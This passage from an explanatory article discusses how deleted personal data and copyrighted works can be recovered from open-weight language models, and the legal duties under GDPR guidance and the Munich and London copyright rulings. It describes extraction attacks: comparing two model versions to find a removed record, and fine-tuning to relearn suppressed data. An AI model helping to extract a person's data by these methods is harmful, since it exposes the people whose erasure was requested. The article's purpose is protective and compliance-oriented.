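These conditions favour the attacker. For the news articles and biology papers, the attacker already had half of each passage or sentence. The two versions came from the same training recipe and differed only in the deleted documents. The researchers chose $w$ partly by its success on the news articles, so those scores may be slightly high. A record among billions of pretraining documents would probably leave a fainter difference, and nobody has shown that the attack works at that scale. But an attacker with open weights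 needs only two downloads, and developers often keep several versions of a model online.

### Timing and announcing a correction

Without a correction, every new user gets the version that contains the record, so the results don't justify leaving it in place. But they do affect how a developer should publish the correction.

Removing the data before the first release is much better than removing it afterwards, because outsiders then never have two versions to compare. If the model has already been released, the developer should take down the old file on the day the new one appears. Existing copies will remain, but fewer people will be able to get both versions. The developer should also avoid publishing the correction as a small adapter for the old model, because users could leave the adapter off, and anyone seeking the deleted data would get both versions in a single download.

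An announcement should give the affected version numbers and the general kind of data removed, but never name the person who requested the deletion. Someone who reads that version 1.1 removes Alice's record knows whose details to look for and which two files to compare.

Combining several deletions into one release hides who requested them, but does little to protect someone the attacker is already targeting. Wu and colleagues found that the size of the deleted set made little difference. Adding new material in the same update doesn't help much either. Even when they added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, the attack still recovered more than using the old version alone did. Adding random noise during retraining worked better. High levels of noise removed most of the attacker's advantage, but the model then did barely better on the retained articles than one that had never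 trained on them.

### When the weights count as personal data

The GDPR's right to erasure comes with two duties concerning data that have left the company. Under Article 17(2), a company that has made the data public must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who process them that the person wants all copies erased. When a company erases data, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also say who the recipients are. Both are duties to inform, and neither requires a developer to retrieve copies from others.

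The duties apply to a model only if its weights contain personal data. National regulators had no common position on this in 2024, when Ireland's regulator put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which they coordinate. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk that someone will extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

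The regulator has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Relevant factors include the cost and time, the technology available, and other information the person might have. The EDPB accepts that regulators may demand more testing for a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack with an unknown range of methods, than for one that only employees can use. It also notes that measures aimed at a model's outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction, which is a strong reason not to rely on suppression for an open-weight model.

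The EDPB does not mention fine-tuning as a means of extraction. Its examples of attacks to test for include membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, but it says the list is not exhaustive. A regulator would probably count fine-tuning. In the Enron tests, fine-tuning on only 50 examples undid most of the removal achieved by gradient ascent. Accidental recovery should also count, because the test covers data obtained unintentionally and regulators should consider unintended uses of the model.

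A developer could reply that nobody is reasonably likely to collect 50 examples and train a model to find a stranger's old email address. That argument may be persuasive for a dull fact about a private person, but it is much weaker for medical records or for a person someone has a motive to trace.

A regulator would also have to distinguish recovery from new learning, and French guidance suggests how. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, says a provider is not responsible for personal data in an output if the model inferred them from the user's prompt rather than producing them from its own "memory". If the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, a downstream user is responsible for details supplied by their training data, while details recovered from the weights count against the developer. A comparison with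 a retrained reference would then be legal as well as scientific evidence. This extension to fine-tuning is an inference, because the CNIL wrote about prompts.

The EDPB says a regulator may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance if it can't confirm from a developer's records that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous. The records should include who tested the model, when, how and with what results. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered, so a developer who tested only prompts has no evidence that the model resists fine-tuning.

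If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully but then made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, so the earlier breach should not affect that operation. If the model still contains personal data, a business that deploys it has to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't build it unlawfully. Downstream users who keep an old version after a regulator or court has found a breach would have trouble showing that they had made this check.

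### The view from Hamburg

Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite position in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model does not store personal data, because it holds fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, not records about individuals. On this view, people can still assert their rights over the training data and a system's outputs, but they cannot have personal data erased from the weights because the weights contain none. Whoever ran the fine-tuning and used the output would then be responsible for any personal data recovered.

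Hamburg is right that no single weight stands for Alice, but relearning tests show that someone can still get facts out of all the weights together. In an opinion published five months later, the EDPB also rejects the idea that the form of storage decides the matter. It says that information can relate to a person even when the encoding hides the connection, and that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of the opinion, but it is guidance and not a court ruling, so a developer could still argue for Hamburg's view, though relying on it would be risky.

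### What the CNIL expects of a developer

The CNIL gives the most practical advice on corrections. It accepts that a developer can usually show that current techniques can't identify which weights hold a particular person's data. But it says tests and attacks can sometimes reveal whether a model has learned something about the person, and recommends querying generative models with carefully chosen questions. It stresses that its view of what is feasible holds only for the current state of the art. It doesn't mention relearning tests, but a developer who ran one and saw a person's details return would find it hard to claim it didn't know the model held them.

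If the GDPR applies to the model and the developer still has the training data, the CNIL wants the developer to consider retraining unless that would be disproportionate. Whether it is disproportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and how much harm their disclosure would do. The developer can retrain periodically, so that one run deals with several requests. It normally has one month to answer a request, and can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous. A company that retrains every three months could therefore just meet the deadline, but only when it can justify the extension.

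The developer then has to give its users the updated model, "if necessary by contractually requiring them to use only a regularly updated version". PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports the same advice in the final recommendations. The advice suits a model supplied to known customers better than one anybody can download.

For shared datasets, the CNIL also recommends logging downloads, especially in the riskiest cases, and including a licence term that obliges anyone who reuses the data to apply erasures too. It doesn't extend this advice to model weights, but the same reasons apply to them. The CNIL accepts that the publisher of an open-source dataset may be unable to identify every recipient. A developer who keeps no record of downloads might cite this to avoid the duty to notify recipients, but the argument is weak if the developer could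 easily have kept one.

The CNIL also announced that it would issue recommendations in the second half of 2025 on models that are not anonymous and on the special case of open source. Until a regulator addresses open weights directly, developers have to reason by analogy from advice about datasets and customers.

### The EU reform has not passed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under one clause, a developer who finds sensitive data, such as health information, in a model would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. Another clause provided for safeguards against the disclosure of data that a model "residually" retains.

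None of this is law. Member state governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. Every line could still change, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

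The governments' text would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI models without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest", though people could still object. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the text would keep the present definition of personal data. If both points survive, the reform would make training on personal data easier to justify without changing when weights count as personal data.

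The Commission's fallback suits hosted models, but an open-weight developer gives third parties the full weights. If those weights still contain sensitive data that fine-tuning can recover, suppression seems unlikely to satisfy the clause.

### Copyright in Munich

Copyright raises the similar question of whether the weights contain a copy of a work. A Munich court has twice said that they can. On 11 November 2025, it ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to RAUE (2026), the law firm that represented GEMA in a second case, the court held that memorizing protected song lyrics inside a model can amount to reproduction. OpenAI appealed, and the case was pending before the Munich Court of Appeals in August 2026, as Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) report.

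The second case was against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. On 31 July 2026 the court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs in the model's parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* describes the reasoning. The court compared the songs in the training data with the model's outputs and inferred that the model had memorized them. It held that a work can be fixed in probability values, and likened this to compressing music into an MP3 file. The outputs did not have to be identical to the songs. The judgment was not final and Suno could appeal.

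GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, a title and a style, with no instructions about the melody. One song appeared after 176 identical prompts, another after 124, and the others after 4 to 14. A developer who tests a removal with only a few prompts could therefore miss a song the model can still produce. If each prompt had a 1 in 176 chance of producing the song, ten prompts would have only a 5.5% chance of producing it at least once.

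The court did not have to decide whether recovery by fine-tuning would count, but under its reasoning about storage, it might. If a work fixed in the weights is a copy, it remains one after the developer blocks the prompts that produced it, and a relearning test could reveal it. A filter, or a removal method that only suppresses the work, would then leave the infringement in place.

Other parts of the judgment support the opposite conclusion. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* summarizes the ruling as covering models that reproduce works in response to "relatively simple prompts". The court held Suno responsible for its outputs because the prompts were open-ended and didn't determine what the model would produce. Someone who collects training text, chooses a recipe and runs it contributes far more to the result than a user who writes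 an open-ended prompt. Evidence from fine-tuning therefore seems more useful to a rights holder who complains about what the file contains than to one who complains about what a downstream user generated with it.

The court found a reproduction in Germany because servers there held copies of the model. By the same reasoning, anyone who downloads an open-weight model containing a protected song to a computer in Germany makes a copy of the song. The court did not address whether the developer would be liable for those copies.

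### Copyright in London

The High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which owns a large collection of photographs, sued the model's developer, Stability AI. On 4 November 2025 the court found that the trained model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works, as the law firm Ward Hadaway explains. But the court accepted that an infringing "article" can be intangible, according to *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025), so a file of weights could in principle be one.

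The two courts disagree partly because they had different evidence. The Munich judges had recognizable songs in front of them, while the London court made a finding of fact about one image generator and one collection of pictures. If someone showed that a different model reproduced particular photographs after fine-tuning on other images, a British court could find that the model stored them. This would be evidence against the developer on the point that Getty lost, though no judge in the case has ruled on evidence of this kind.

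Getty had permission to appeal, and its arguments reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal is about the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, reports Getty's argument that an article can be an infringing copy even if it contains no actual copy. Under this argument, as *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* describes it, the test is whether making the article in the UK would have infringed copyright.

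If Getty wins on that point, removing the pictures after training may be no defence to this kind of claim, because the developer would still have copied them to make the model. Only a model trained without them would be safe. Whether fine-tuning can recover them would then hardly matter, because the claim wouldn't depend on what the weights contain. If Getty loses, the contents of the weights remain the central question.

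The outcome also matters to downstream users. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that this branch of UK law covers dealings with infringing goods after they are made. It generally applies to people who know or have reason to believe that the goods infringe. A developer's public notice that an old version contained protected works could give readers such a reason. That might persuade businesses to update, but it might also make the developer reluctant to publish the notice.

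The EU's highest court has not yet settled the matter. In November 2026, one of its advisers suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini model that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and it concerned a hosted system's output, so it gives little guidance on a downloaded model that reproduces a text only after someone else has trained it further.

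### Steps after release

A developer can't comply with any of these duties without knowing what it released. For every version, it should record the date, the training data used, the removals made and the tests run on the exact file. It should also keep a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. The developer can use the hash to find identical copies under other names, but not modified versions, because fine-tuning or converting the model to another number format changes the fingerprint. The record should refer to deletion requests by a code, because a list of names and the versions from which they were removed would show someone comparing versions where to look.

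If people have to register before they download the model, the developer can notify them of corrections. This is the most direct way to carry out the duties under Articles 17(2) and 19. The developer can ask downstream users to replace version 1.0 with version 1.1 and repeat any fine-tuning on the new weights. Asking them to delete Alice's record from the weights wouldn't help, because no one can find it there. Registration raises its own privacy concerns and deters some people, and the notice never reaches anyone who got the model from a friend or another site.

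Repeating the fine-tuning is a lot to ask of a hobbyist who trained a model once and lost the data. A possible shortcut is to add the difference between the two official versions to the descendant:

$$\theta_{\text{descendant}}+(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_1$ is the corrected version. This can work only if the correction was a modest edit, since the weights of a model retrained from scratch don't correspond to the old ones. Even after an edit, the user's own fine-tuning may already have reversed part of what the removal relied on. The developer should try this on several popular descendants and run a relearning test on the results before recommending it.

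Licence terms can require users to move to the current version within a fixed time and to pass the same condition on with any model derived from theirs. That extends the CNIL's advice about customers to the public. The terms have to be in the licence from the first release, because some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant permission irrevocably, and a developer who used one can't add the condition to copies already in circulation. Even a well-drafted term is hard to enforce, since a developer can't see what runs on private computers. It will mostly influence companies, which have lawyers and something to lose, while anonymous users who want the deleted material will ignore it.

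Hosting sites are the best place to reach descendants, because their pages often name the model each one came from. The developer can ask a site to remove exact copies of the old version, mark its descendants as outdated and forward a notice to their owners. It should begin with its own page, because sites such as Hugging Face keep the history of each repository, and uploading a corrected file over the old one can leave the old one available there.

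A site may refuse to take down thousands of useful models over one person's record, and its refusal would be reasonable if the record is hard to extract. A stronger case, such as an image generator that produces a private person's likeness on request, might justify a broader takedown. A takedown would not remove copies from other sites or from people's own disks. Since most descendants have few users, the developer should contact the owners of the most popular ones first. If a few of those owners switch to the corrected weights, most new downloads may be free of the record, but people who already have the old file can keep using it.
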